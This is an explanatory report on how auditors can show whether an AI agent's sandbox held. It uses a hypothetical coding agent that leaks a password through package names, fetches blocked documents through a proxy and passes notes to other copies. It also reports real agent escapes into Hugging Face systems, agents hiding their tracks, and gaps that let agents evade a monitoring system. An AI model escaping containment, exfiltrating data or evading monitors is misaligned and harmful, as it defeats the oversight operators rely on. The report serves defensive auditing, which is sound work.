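# Audit evidence for AI agent containment: what red-team tests, logs and alerts can prove about a sandbox

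## Agents, sandboxes and the claim that containment held

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to run shell commands, open web pages, edit files and call other programs. To limit what those actions can reach, an organisation can run them in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment with few and known ways out. Security engineers recommend sandboxing any untrusted software, but *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, reports anecdotally that most people who use coding agents run them without one.

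When an organisation uses a sandbox, someone eventually has to tell a customer, a regulator or a board whether the agent stayed inside it over a given period. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

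Whether containment held depends mostly on the system around the model, and only partly on the model's behaviour. Rashidi (2026) explains the distinction in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers: even a well-behaved model can do damage if nothing constrains its actions, and an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the system blocks the action regardless of intent.

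### The vocabulary

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an agent system into two parts: one or more generative AI models, and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. The model only produces text. To run a test suite, for example, it writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffolding reads the request, runs the command and returns the output to the model as text. Each request is called a tool call, and a tool-call log records each request and its result.

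A sandbox can enclose the place where an agent's actions happen without containing the model itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its evaluation software, Inspect, on this separation. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set-up in which the controlling software sits outside the sandbox and sends commands into it in response to the model's output.

NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* gives the standard definition: a controlled environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from any system resource it isn't authorised to use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds an important condition, that a sandbox works only if it mediates all the relevant effects. The paper's example is IronClaw, an agent framework that sandboxes a tool when the agent calls it directly, but not when the call goes through a server that uses the Model Context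 Protocol (a common way to connect tools to models). An agent that uses both kinds of tool is therefore only partly sandboxed.

The boundary is the full set of limits between a sandbox and everything outside it, and it includes the services the agent may use. Egress is outbound traffic. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or detect an unwanted event, such as a firewall rule or a second engineer's weekly review of the firewall rules. NIST keeps a general catalogue of security controls and plans versions of it for single agents and for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an outline for predictive AI. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Auditors of agent sandboxes therefore have no agent-specific NIST list to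 work through yet.

"Red team" and "SIEM" are terms from ordinary corporate security. NIST's glossary entry *red team* defines the first as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attacks on an organisation. For a sandbox, this means people or other agents who try to cross the boundary with the owner's permission. A SIEM (security information and event management) tool is software that gathers security records from many systems. NIST's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* mainly describes the single interface through which staff see those records. A SIEM also raises alerts, either by fixed rule or because something looks anomalous, and these matter at least as much to an auditor.

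### What containers, virtual machines and network rules separate

People say "sandbox" for several mechanisms that cut in different places.

A container gives each application its own view of the operating system, limited to its own files and processes. Its image holds the application's executables and libraries. Everything else comes from the host machine's kernel, as Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*. The kernel is the core of an operating system, through which all other programs reach files, memory and the network. Containers on one machine share it. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, states that a kernel bug in one container is therefore a bug in all of them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the Kubernetes container platform,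 rules out standard containers for agents that execute code they have generated, because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to break the simulation software before it reaches the host. Virtual machines used to be slow and heavy, but Firecracker, the virtual-machine software that *Tracekit Box* uses, simulates only a handful of devices and starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. This makes it practical to use a fresh machine for every job. gVisor, a middle option, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, so fewer requests reach the real kernel, but programs run somewhat slower.

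Network rules limit which destinations a machine can reach, but they don't stop an agent from breaking out onto the host. Even the best virtual machine can't prevent an agent from posting a password to a public website if the connection is open. AISI's sandboxing protocol therefore grades isolation on three separate axes: which tools the model has, how well the host is protected, and what the network lets through.

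*Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a coding-agent sandbox with two versions, a container for work that needs a graphics processor and a virtual machine for everything else. The designers consider the container's isolation weaker. Both versions send their traffic through one proxy that denies requests by default. In the container version, firewall rules reject any connection from the agent's user account except to that proxy.

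Where the rules run matters as much as what they are, because an agent that has taken over a kernel can rewrite a firewall running inside it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that a supervisor enforcing policy and keeping logs is only as strong as its isolation from the agent. Its design puts the supervisor and the agent in separate virtual machines and relies on the processor's hardware to keep them apart.

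### Ninety days behind a package proxy

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent for 90 days. The agent fixes bugs and writes tests, often as several copies at once, each working on its own task in its own virtual machine. Control software outside the machines connects to each one, sends commands and reads the results. Code inside the sandbox can open only one connection outward, to a package proxy, an internal server that fetches open-source packages from public registries and passes them on. A firewall drops everything else. On day 91 an auditor arrives to report on whether containment held.

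OpenAI describes a fairly ordinary arrangement in which it controlled the network boundary of its research containers separately from the containers themselves. The containers took their packages from an internal mirror so that they would not contact public registries directly.

The proxy needs internet access to fetch packages, so only the proxy's own logic separates the sandbox from the internet. The command channel also carries information out of the sandbox, because results return along it. Both facts are easy to miss on a diagram. The company has to count the command channel as part of the boundary and say what may pass through it. AISI mentions that a sandboxed agent might in future use injection attacks to reach the code of Inspect, AISI's own software, on the other side of the channel.

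### Five claims

Ask the company's engineers whether the sandbox is secure and they may, without noticing, answer any of five different questions.

1. The design was sound: the rules, if enforced, should stop the crossings that the company worries about.
2. The configuration matched the design.
3. The boundary operated throughout the 90 days.
4. Nothing crossed it in those days.
5. Nothing will cross it later.

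Suppose the design document requires the firewall to drop all outgoing traffic except traffic to the proxy, over both versions of the internet protocol, IPv4 and IPv6. The engineer who builds the machines writes the rule for IPv4 but forgets the one for IPv6. The design is still sound, but the sandbox doesn't block outgoing IPv6 traffic.

The opposite mismatch also occurs and seems to be common. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a tool that searches for ways around lists of forbidden commands and confirms them by running them. Its developers tested it on 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A company could install one of those lists exactly as written, and an auditor who compared the file with the document would find no discrepancy. Rashidi also observes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy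 author and does not address errors in the policy itself.

A sandbox can also fail when its configuration is correct. In this example, the firewall process crashes on day 41, and the host forwards all traffic for six hours, until somebody restarts it. The configuration file is unchanged from day 40 and still matches the design line by line, but the firewall lacked what auditors call operating effectiveness. A control has operating effectiveness if it worked as designed for the whole period, which is separate from whether it was well designed or correctly configured.

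A sandbox can leak information even when its controls work as designed. On day 58 the agent, which has come across a password in the code it is repairing, asks the proxy for a series of nonexistent packages whose names contain pieces of that password. The proxy forwards each query to a public registry. The registry replies that the package doesn't exist, but by then it has received the name, and with it a piece of the password. The firewall dropped the traffic it was meant to drop, and the proxy forwarded well-formed package requests, as it was designed to do.

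That case counts against the design too, and it shows why the fourth claim needs its own evidence. In practice, a judgement that the design is sound covers only the attacks that the designers thought of. The first three claims would together imply the fourth if "sound" meant that the rules would stop every possible crossing, but nobody can establish that for a system of any size.

The fifth claim covers a different period and quite possibly a different system. A report that nothing crossed the sandbox boundary in the first 90 days remains true even if the company moves to a newer model on day 97, or someone publishes a vulnerability in the proxy software that day, and something crosses on day 98.

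### A definition with four parameters

"Containment held" is a version of the fourth claim, but it is too vague to audit unless it specifies the boundary, the period, the kinds of crossing, and how capable the agent is. The full statement then reads as follows.

> Containment held for boundary B, period T, kinds of crossing K and agents A if and only if, during T, no agent in A caused a crossing of B of any kind in K, except by using a permitted route in a permitted way.

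An attempt that the firewall drops does not count as a crossing, and neither does a leak by an employee, because no agent caused it. The definition deliberately leaves out the agent's motives, because agents can act out of scope without any hostile purpose. Rashidi cites measurements in which agents took harmless but out-of-scope actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting.

For three of the parameters, a broad claim implies any narrower claim within it. If containment held for 90 days, it held for any 30 of them. If it held for a list of crossings or a group of agents, it held for any part of that list and each member of that group. The reverse inferences are not valid, so a company that wants a favourable report has an incentive to define all three parameters narrowly.

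An agent can cross one boundary of a sandbox without crossing another. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine onto the host and goes no further is still inside the company's network. If an agent sends a password out in package names, information has left the network even though the virtual machine is intact. A report that refers only to "the sandbox" therefore leaves the reader to guess which boundary it means.

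Kinds of crossing can include an agent learning things its operator meant to hide, as well as the connection to a forbidden website that most people picture. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes a test in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and prompted it to find out as much as it could about its own deployment. The sandbox at first blocked all outside access except internal proxies to language models. The agent inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's DNS settings (the settings for looking up network addresses). It also made a single request to an internal service that returned over a thousand names of fine-tuned models, and used them to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. Reading a settings file requires no outbound connection, so a discovery like the employee's name leaves containment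 intact if K lists only outbound connections. Containment failed if K also includes the agent learning things that the operator meant to hide.

The claim needs a capability parameter, A, because readers will apply the result to the next agent, which may be stronger, even if the auditor doesn't invite them to. Whether anything crossed during the 90 days is a fact about the past, and for that period A strictly only names the agents that ran, which matters if the company changed models on day 60. The benchmark in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* directly measures the ability to escape by planting known weaknesses in containers, such as misconfigurations, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. According to Rashidi, capable frontier models can find and exploit these weaknesses. A misconfigured container may well hold a weaker model however long it runs. Capability also has to cover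 more than the model's name. In its notice, NIST asks respondents how far the effectiveness of controls varies with model capability, scaffolding, tools and deployment method. All of these belong in the description of A, along with the time and number of attempts each agent had.

Abdollahi and colleagues specify most of these items for their own system, and their threat model is a fair template. The boundary is a pair of virtual devices that carry all the agent's file and network requests. The adversary controls everything in the agent's virtual machine, including the kernel, and may collude with the host. The guarantees exclude denial of service, misuse of remote services that the policy allows, and some covert channels (ways of passing information through a mechanism not meant for communication). They have no time period because a design guarantee holds as long as its assumptions do, whereas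 an auditor's statement about what happened always covers a specific period.

### Three cases

**The agent misuses a permitted service.** On day 33, one copy of the agent needs a document from a public website, but the firewall blocks the direct route. The agent discovers that the proxy will fetch any web address if the request is formatted as a package request, and it gets the document that way.

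Whether containment held depends on what the company had permitted in writing before day 1. If it permitted "connections to the proxy", the agent took a permitted route and the auditor would have to report no crossing, which is absurd. If it permitted "requests to the proxy for packages from these registries", fetching the document was a crossing. The definition requires a permitted use of a permitted route so that companies have to write the second kind of permission. The date also matters, because a company that can write its permissions on day 91 can always say it had allowed whatever happened.

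**Two isolated agents exchange messages without reaching the internet.** The proxy also lets its users store packages for the company's own builds. One copy of the agent stores a small file there with a question in its name. Another copy, working on a different task, lists the directory, sees the question and stores an answer. None of this traffic leaves the company's network. OpenAI reports the same behavior in its own training runs in May 2026, where agents left one another notes in the package service with shared credentials, "without exploiting a vulnerability".

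Containment held if the boundary was drawn around the whole group of machines, but failed if it was drawn around each copy and messages between copies counted as crossings. An auditor who looked only at internet traffic would have reported that containment held and might not have known about the failure. The company has to decide in advance whether its agents are supposed to be separate from one another and, if so, which low-level channels between them count. For example, two copies on one physical machine could in principle signal to each other by slowing down a processor they share, without using any files. Very few companies could produce evidence about such channels, and a report that explicitly excludes them is more useful than one that doesn't mention them.

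**The agent never tests the sandbox.** For 90 days, every copy of the agent requests well-known packages from the proxy, installs them and continues its work. The IPv6 rule has been missing since day 1, but no copy attempts any other connection.

Containment held, in the sense that no agent caused a crossing of any kind. The second and third claims are still false, because the configuration never matched the design and half of the firewall never operated. Even with the missing rule in place, the traffic records for the 90 days would look the same, because the rule would have had no packet to drop. A true statement that containment held can therefore depend entirely on what the agent happened to do, and give no information about what the control would have done if the agent had sent forbidden traffic. To report on the firewall as well as on the 90 days, the auditor needs somebody to send traffic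 that the firewall should drop.

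## What auditors accept as evidence that a control worked

Financial auditors often face the problem of the missing IPv6 rule. A company may require two managers to approve any payment above $10,000. If nobody makes such a payment during the year, the accounts look the same whether or not the approval rule works. Auditing standards set out what an auditor needs before relying on a control like that. They are probably the best-tested rules available for reporting on an AI sandbox, though they aren't binding for that work.

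In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies, and its rule on evidence is *AS 1105*. Most other countries use or adapt International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB is rewriting ISA 500, and its draft, *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026), is open for comment until 15 December 2026. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text. The changes in its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* include a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records. Until the new version takes effect, auditors use the current one, which agrees with AS 1105 on nearly everything that matters here.

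### Quantity and quality

Both standards require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness refers to its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk is higher, and less corroboration when each piece of evidence is better. The PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality.

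The company in the 90-day example therefore couldn't prove that its firewall worked by saving a screenshot of a green "firewall healthy" light every morning. If the light only shows that the firewall process is running, taking 90 screenshots instead of one would not reveal the missing IPv6 rule.

Relevance is how the evidence relates to what the auditor wants to know. It depends on whether the procedure tests the control directly, when the auditor carries it out, how detailed the information is, and whether the procedure looks for overstatement or understatement. The last factor matters a great deal for containment. If the company hands over a list of three security incidents and the auditor investigates each one, this can show that a listed incident never happened, but it can't reveal one left off the list. In accounting, a test for overstatement checks whether recorded items exist, and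 a test for understatement checks whether the record is complete.

When a company claims that nothing crossed the sandbox boundary, it is claiming that an empty list of crossings is complete. The list has no entries to check, so the auditor has to start from a separate record, such as the public package registry's log of requests from the company's address. The auditor can then look for each request in the proxy's log. If one is missing, either the proxy's log has a gap or something reached the registry by another route.

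The PCAOB considers evidence generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. But if an independent package registry keeps only daily totals, those totals won't help an auditor find a password that an agent has split across package names.

### Records that the company made itself

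Nearly all the evidence in a sandbox audit comes from the audited company, including the configuration, the logs, the incident tickets and the staff's own account. The PCAOB requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of such information or the company's controls over them. Auditors must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. ISA 500 contains a similar rule. In financial audits, 17% of the deficiencies that US audit inspectors identified in the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles involved too little testing of company-produced information or other data, or of the controls over it.

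The rule gives the auditor three things to check in the proxy's log. To check accuracy, the auditor can send a few requests with distinctive package names and see whether the log shows those names exactly. To check completeness, the auditor needs an outside count, such as the cloud provider's meter of traffic leaving the proxy. The third check, for precision, is easy to forget. If the log cuts off every package name after 40 characters, an agent could put the password after that point, and the log would contain no trace of the leak even if it recorded every request and got the first 40 characters right.

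Records from outside sources become less reliable if they pass through the company first. A paragraph in the auditing rules now covers this case and, according to the PCAOB (2025), applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. When a company passes on electronic information that it received from someone else, the auditor has to understand where it came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor then tests whether the company modified it, or tests the controls that should have prevented changes. The paragraph covers, for example, a traffic record that the company's engineers downloaded from the cloud provider and e-mailed to the auditor. It is usually simpler for the provider to send the record directly to the auditor.

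If two sources disagree, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever work resolves the inconsistency and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. Suppose the provider's meter shows four gigabytes leaving the host on day 41, but the proxy's log accounts for only one. Investigating the difference would lead the auditor to the six hours when the firewall was down.

### Asking, watching, reading and redoing

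Auditors test a control in four main ways. Inquiry means asking people who know about the control, and observation means watching them operate it. Inspection means examining records, files or equipment. Reperformance means that the auditor independently carries out the control again. Sending a firewall a packet it should drop is close to reperformance, because the auditor makes the control do its job and sees the result.

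*AS 1105* describes these procedures without ranking them. AS 2201, a companion standard on internal control, ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection, and reperformance. The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as support for a conclusion that a control is effective, however many people the auditor asks.

The missing IPv6 rule illustrates the ranking. The engineer who forgot the rule will say in good faith that the firewall blocks everything. Her usual test uses IPv4, so it passes even with the auditor watching. Reading the rule file exposes the gap if the auditor knows that the two protocols need separate rules. Sending an IPv6 packet exposes it even if the auditor has never seen a rule file.

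The ranking of procedures is less helpful for the day-41 outage. A packet that the auditor sends on day 91 shows only what the firewall does that day. To learn about day 41, the auditor has to inspect a record that a machine wrote on day 41. Inspection ranks lower than sending a packet, but it can be more relevant to a claim about a whole period. To get evidence that is both strong and relevant to the period, the auditor has to send packets during it, on days the engineers don't know in advance.

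The PCAOB warns that observation is evidence only for the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched. The same seems to be true of AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. Watching agents behave well inside a sandbox for an afternoon is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a 90-day period.

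Security assessors in the US government use a different vocabulary for much the same procedures. NIST's guide to assessing its security controls, SP 800-53A, has three methods: examine, interview and test. An assessor examines documents, mechanisms and activities (so watching someone work counts as examining), interviews people, and tests a mechanism by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. The guide lists possible subjects of each method for each control. To assess the protection of a network boundary, for example, an assessor might examine the firewall's configuration and the design documents, interview the administrators, and test the boundary mechanism itself. The assessor then finds each part of a control either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

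NIST also defines three levels of rigor for an assessment, called basic, focused and comprehensive. A basic test assumes no knowledge of how the mechanism works inside, and a comprehensive test assumes full knowledge. In the example, a tester who knew nothing of the proxy's code would probably try some forbidden web addresses, see the requests fail and stop, while a tester who had read the code would notice the flaw that the agent used on day 33.

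### What the two types of SOC 2 report cover

Companies often commission a SOC 2 report to show customers that their systems are secure. An independent accountant examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which cover security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality and a few other subjects. The profession's standard way of separating the design of controls from their operating effectiveness is to issue two types of report.

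In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether, as of a single date, the company's description of its system is fair and its controls were suitably designed. A Type 2 report covers a period, usually three to twelve months. It adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout that period, and it lists each test the accountant performed and the result.

For the sandbox, a Type 1 report dated day 1 would address the claim that the design was sound. It would also touch on whether the configuration matched the design, because a system description isn't fair if it includes a firewall that doesn't exist. A Type 2 report on the 90 days would also address the third claim, that the boundary operated throughout. If the accountant found the day 41 outage, the report would list it as a deviation, and the accountant would have to decide whether it was serious enough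 to qualify the opinion. A customer who reads only the opinion page could miss the outage.

Neither type of report covers the claim that nothing crossed the sandbox boundary. The accountant gives an opinion on controls, and the password leaked on day 58 without any control malfunctioning. Neither type covers the future, and Type 2 reports normally include a warning that conditions change and that past effectiveness may not continue.

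A customer should also check which systems the report covers. The company describes its own system and chooses the controls that the accountant tests. It can have a clean Type 2 report on its billing platform while running its agents on machines that the description leaves out.

In financial auditing, AS 2201 lets an auditor test a fully automated control once and rely on that result in later years, because a program normally applies the same rule every time, while a human approver may get tired or careless. This is allowed only if the control hasn't changed and the company has effective controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. An auditor who takes this approach with a firewall would need to check the operations records as well as the change records. The crash on day 41 involved no change to the program, so an auditor who checked only the change records would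 have concluded that the control ran for 90 days.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors also state how sure they are. In a reasonable-assurance engagement, they do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and give a positive opinion that the controls operated effectively, in all material respects. In a limited-assurance engagement, they do less work, accept more risk, and give a negative conclusion that nothing came to their attention to suggest the controls did not operate effectively. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial information, covers both. Auditors aim for reasonable assurance in a SOC 2 examination.

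The negative wording is risky in a report on containment because readers can easily mistake "nothing came to our attention" for "nothing happened". They can judge how much assurance the sentence gives only from the list of work the auditor did, which might be anything from an hour on a video call to reading every line of the proxy's log.

Under the standards, even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. Auditors work to a deadline and a budget, usually from samples, and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. People inside a company can also override a control or collude to get around it.

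Sampling alone can easily miss a short outage. Suppose an auditor picks 25 random moments in the 90 days and checks the records to see whether the firewall was running at each. The outage lasted six of the 2,160 hours, so the chance that at least one of those moments falls inside it is about 7%. Where a script can read the records, the auditor can check all of them instead. A script can go through 90 days of uptime records in seconds, and the PCAOB names automation as one situation in which examining every item may make sense. Reading only the 200 strangest-looking package requests is a sensible way to look for trouble, but the results don't show whether the other requests were safe, and the PCAOB's rules forbid projecting them to the whole.

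Financial auditors also accept that they are more likely to miss fraud than honest mistakes, because fraudsters hide the evidence. AI agents sometimes hide evidence too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises 44 incidents at AI developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The incidents were documented by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and some of the agents tried to cover their tracks. An auditor who assumes that an agent would leave ordinary traces when crossing the sandbox boundary is allowing for mistakes but not for concealment.

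### The file on day 91

Suppose the company gives its auditor the following file, and the auditor applies the tests above.

| Item | Would an auditor accept it? | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The lead engineer's statement that nothing got out | Only alongside other evidence | None by itself |
| The design document, dated before day 1 | Yes, with the auditor's own technical analysis | The design was sound |
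| A firewall configuration that an engineer exported on day 91 | After comparing it with the running machine | The configuration matched the design, on day 91 |
| The configuration's full change history | If nobody could have rewritten the history unnoticed | The configuration matched the design, over the period |
| Forbidden packets that the auditor sent, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Yes | The boundary operated, on day 91 |
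| The host's record of when the firewall process ran | After testing accuracy and completeness | The boundary operated throughout, in part |
| The proxy's log | After testing accuracy, completeness and detail | Nothing crossed, for traffic through the proxy |
| The cloud provider's traffic record, sent straight to the auditor | Yes, as far as its detail goes | Nothing crossed, for traffic that the provider could see |
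| A report from a red team that the company hired on day 20 | After checking the team's skill, scope and ties to the company | The design was sound and the boundary operated, on day 20 |

The file best supports the second and third claims, which are the kind auditors have most practice with. A good change history and uptime record could support a reasonable-assurance opinion that the firewall ran as configured except for six hours on day 41. The auditor would also have to report in the opinion that the configuration lacked a rule.

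The fourth claim is that nothing crossed. The file supports a narrower claim, that the recorded traffic contains no connection to any destination except the proxy and no proxy request outside the written permissions. Even showing this takes more than checking formats, because an auditor would find the password in the day-58 requests only by thinking to look for it. The file contains no evidence about signals between agents through a shared processor, and none for the fifth claim, about the future.

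The company chose and paid the red team, so it could have influenced the team's report. An appendix to *AS 1105* covers specialists whom a company employs or engages. It directs the auditor to assess the specialist's knowledge and standing, and whether the company could significantly affect the specialist's judgement through employment, money, contracts or anything else. The appendix excludes specialists in information technology, but the same criteria suit a hired red team well. The more the company could influence the findings, the more persuasive the evidence the auditor should ask for.

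### Who lets the auditor in

Independence rules bar auditors from owning shares in a listed client, keeping its books and then auditing them, or making its management decisions. Under international standards, auditors can accept a financial audit only if management agrees to give them all relevant information and unrestricted access to the staff they need evidence from.

Outside evaluators of AI developers mostly see only what the developer agrees to let them see, and often publish only what it agrees to let them publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, which is about the most an evaluator in its position can do.

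From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each placed one researcher at OpenAI in a pilot to test the system that monitors the company's own agents. The pilot was separate from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found gaps in what the system monitored and ways agents could have evaded it.

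OpenAI received the full 61-page report. On 22 October the public got a broad summary, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The PCAOB notes that when a third party provides evidence subject to restrictions, the auditor should evaluate how the restrictions affect its reliability. That is hard to do from outside for this summary. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four AI companies, METR could state that the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A reader of the later summary has less information for judging its reliability. The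 findings themselves are fairly credible, since the researchers read the code and OpenAI had no obvious reason to want them published. But until someone repeats the attacks, OpenAI's statement about the fixes is a response to an inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence in the ranking. The findings cover the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while the researchers worked.

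### The November agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers.

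None of these assignments is an audit of containment, though Apollo's comes closest. Apollo will assess four claims, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes from OpenAI's post. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which is at least a claim about what happened. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had already proposed that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims, partly on the model of auditing in other high-stakes industries.

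Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts. Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the devices. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

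Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask for redactions, including of evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

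Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This is partly good audit practice, since an auditor shouldn't base a finding on a conversation alone. Financial auditors also ask management to confirm important statements in writing, and they can't give a clean opinion if management refuses to provide the required written representations. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell the public and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers have to decide for themselves what the refusal means.

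Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The most important objection for an auditor is thezvi's, that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would test operating effectiveness, and tests of that kind make up most of a Type 2 report.

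Still, under the agreements, Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Many private audits lack this disclosure. A containment auditor who later uses Transluce's findings can give them less weight where restricted access weakened them.

### What laws and the Accord ask for

OpenAI presents the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September 2026. In the post that ITPro quotes, OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". That phrase sets no level of assurance or minimum of evidence, so it could describe a week of interviews or 90 days of hostile testing.

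State legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405) have also taken up outside audits of AI. The California bill, as the Assembly considered it in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency. Enrolment would help customers find out who may sign an audit report, but it doesn't settle whether the signer must test the sandbox, for example by sending an IPv6 packet, or may accept the company's logs without checking them.

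Whoever commissions the audit can use the contract to set terms that the governing text leaves open. For the 90-day sandbox, the contract would specify the boundary, the period and the level of assurance, and list the records, machines and people the auditor may access without asking the company first. It would also allow the auditor to publish any refusal of access.

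## Red-team tests of the sandbox boundary

The file the company hands over on day 91 includes a report from the red team it hired on day 20. The team spent that day trying to escape the sandbox and failed. To judge how strong this evidence of containment is, the auditor has to know what the team tried, which a one-page summary usually leaves out.

### How a test runs

Before testing starts, the company and the red team write down the scope, meaning which boundary, kinds of crossing and routes the test will cover. The coding agent's sandbox has at least three boundaries worth testing: between the virtual machine and its host, between the company's network and the internet, and between one copy of the agent and another. A scope that lists only "the virtual machine" leaves out the package proxy.

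Tests also differ in the access the testers start with. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), the paper behind AISI's benchmark SandboxEscapeBench, points out that an agent already has permission to run code inside its container. A test can therefore start there, without the testers having to break in first. It can also start further out, with the testers given administrator rights in the virtual machine or even control of the host. This shows whether the outer layers hold on their own, which testers can't find out if they never get past the inner layers.

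The plan also specifies whether the testers are people, agents or both, and how much they know about the sandbox. People have a budget of hours, and agents have a budget of attempts and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

Each test should have an unambiguous success criterion. A common choice is a flag, a random string that the agent can read only by crossing the boundary. To test the internet boundary, the team can set up an outside server that records whatever arrives from the sandbox. To test whether two copies of the agent can communicate, the team gives a secret to one and checks whether the other can produce it.

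During the test, somebody records the exact version and configuration of the sandbox, every command and when it was run, and any hints the testers received. The record has to include failed attempts, because without them an auditor can't tell whether the team tried four things or 400.

If the red team crosses the sandbox boundary, the company fixes the flaw, and the team repeats the attack and then tries others. OpenAI's experience in July shows why repeating the same attack isn't enough. Agents had been misusing OpenAI's internal package service, and the company opened a security incident on 5 July. According to OpenAI, its security team blocked a known way of gaining extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

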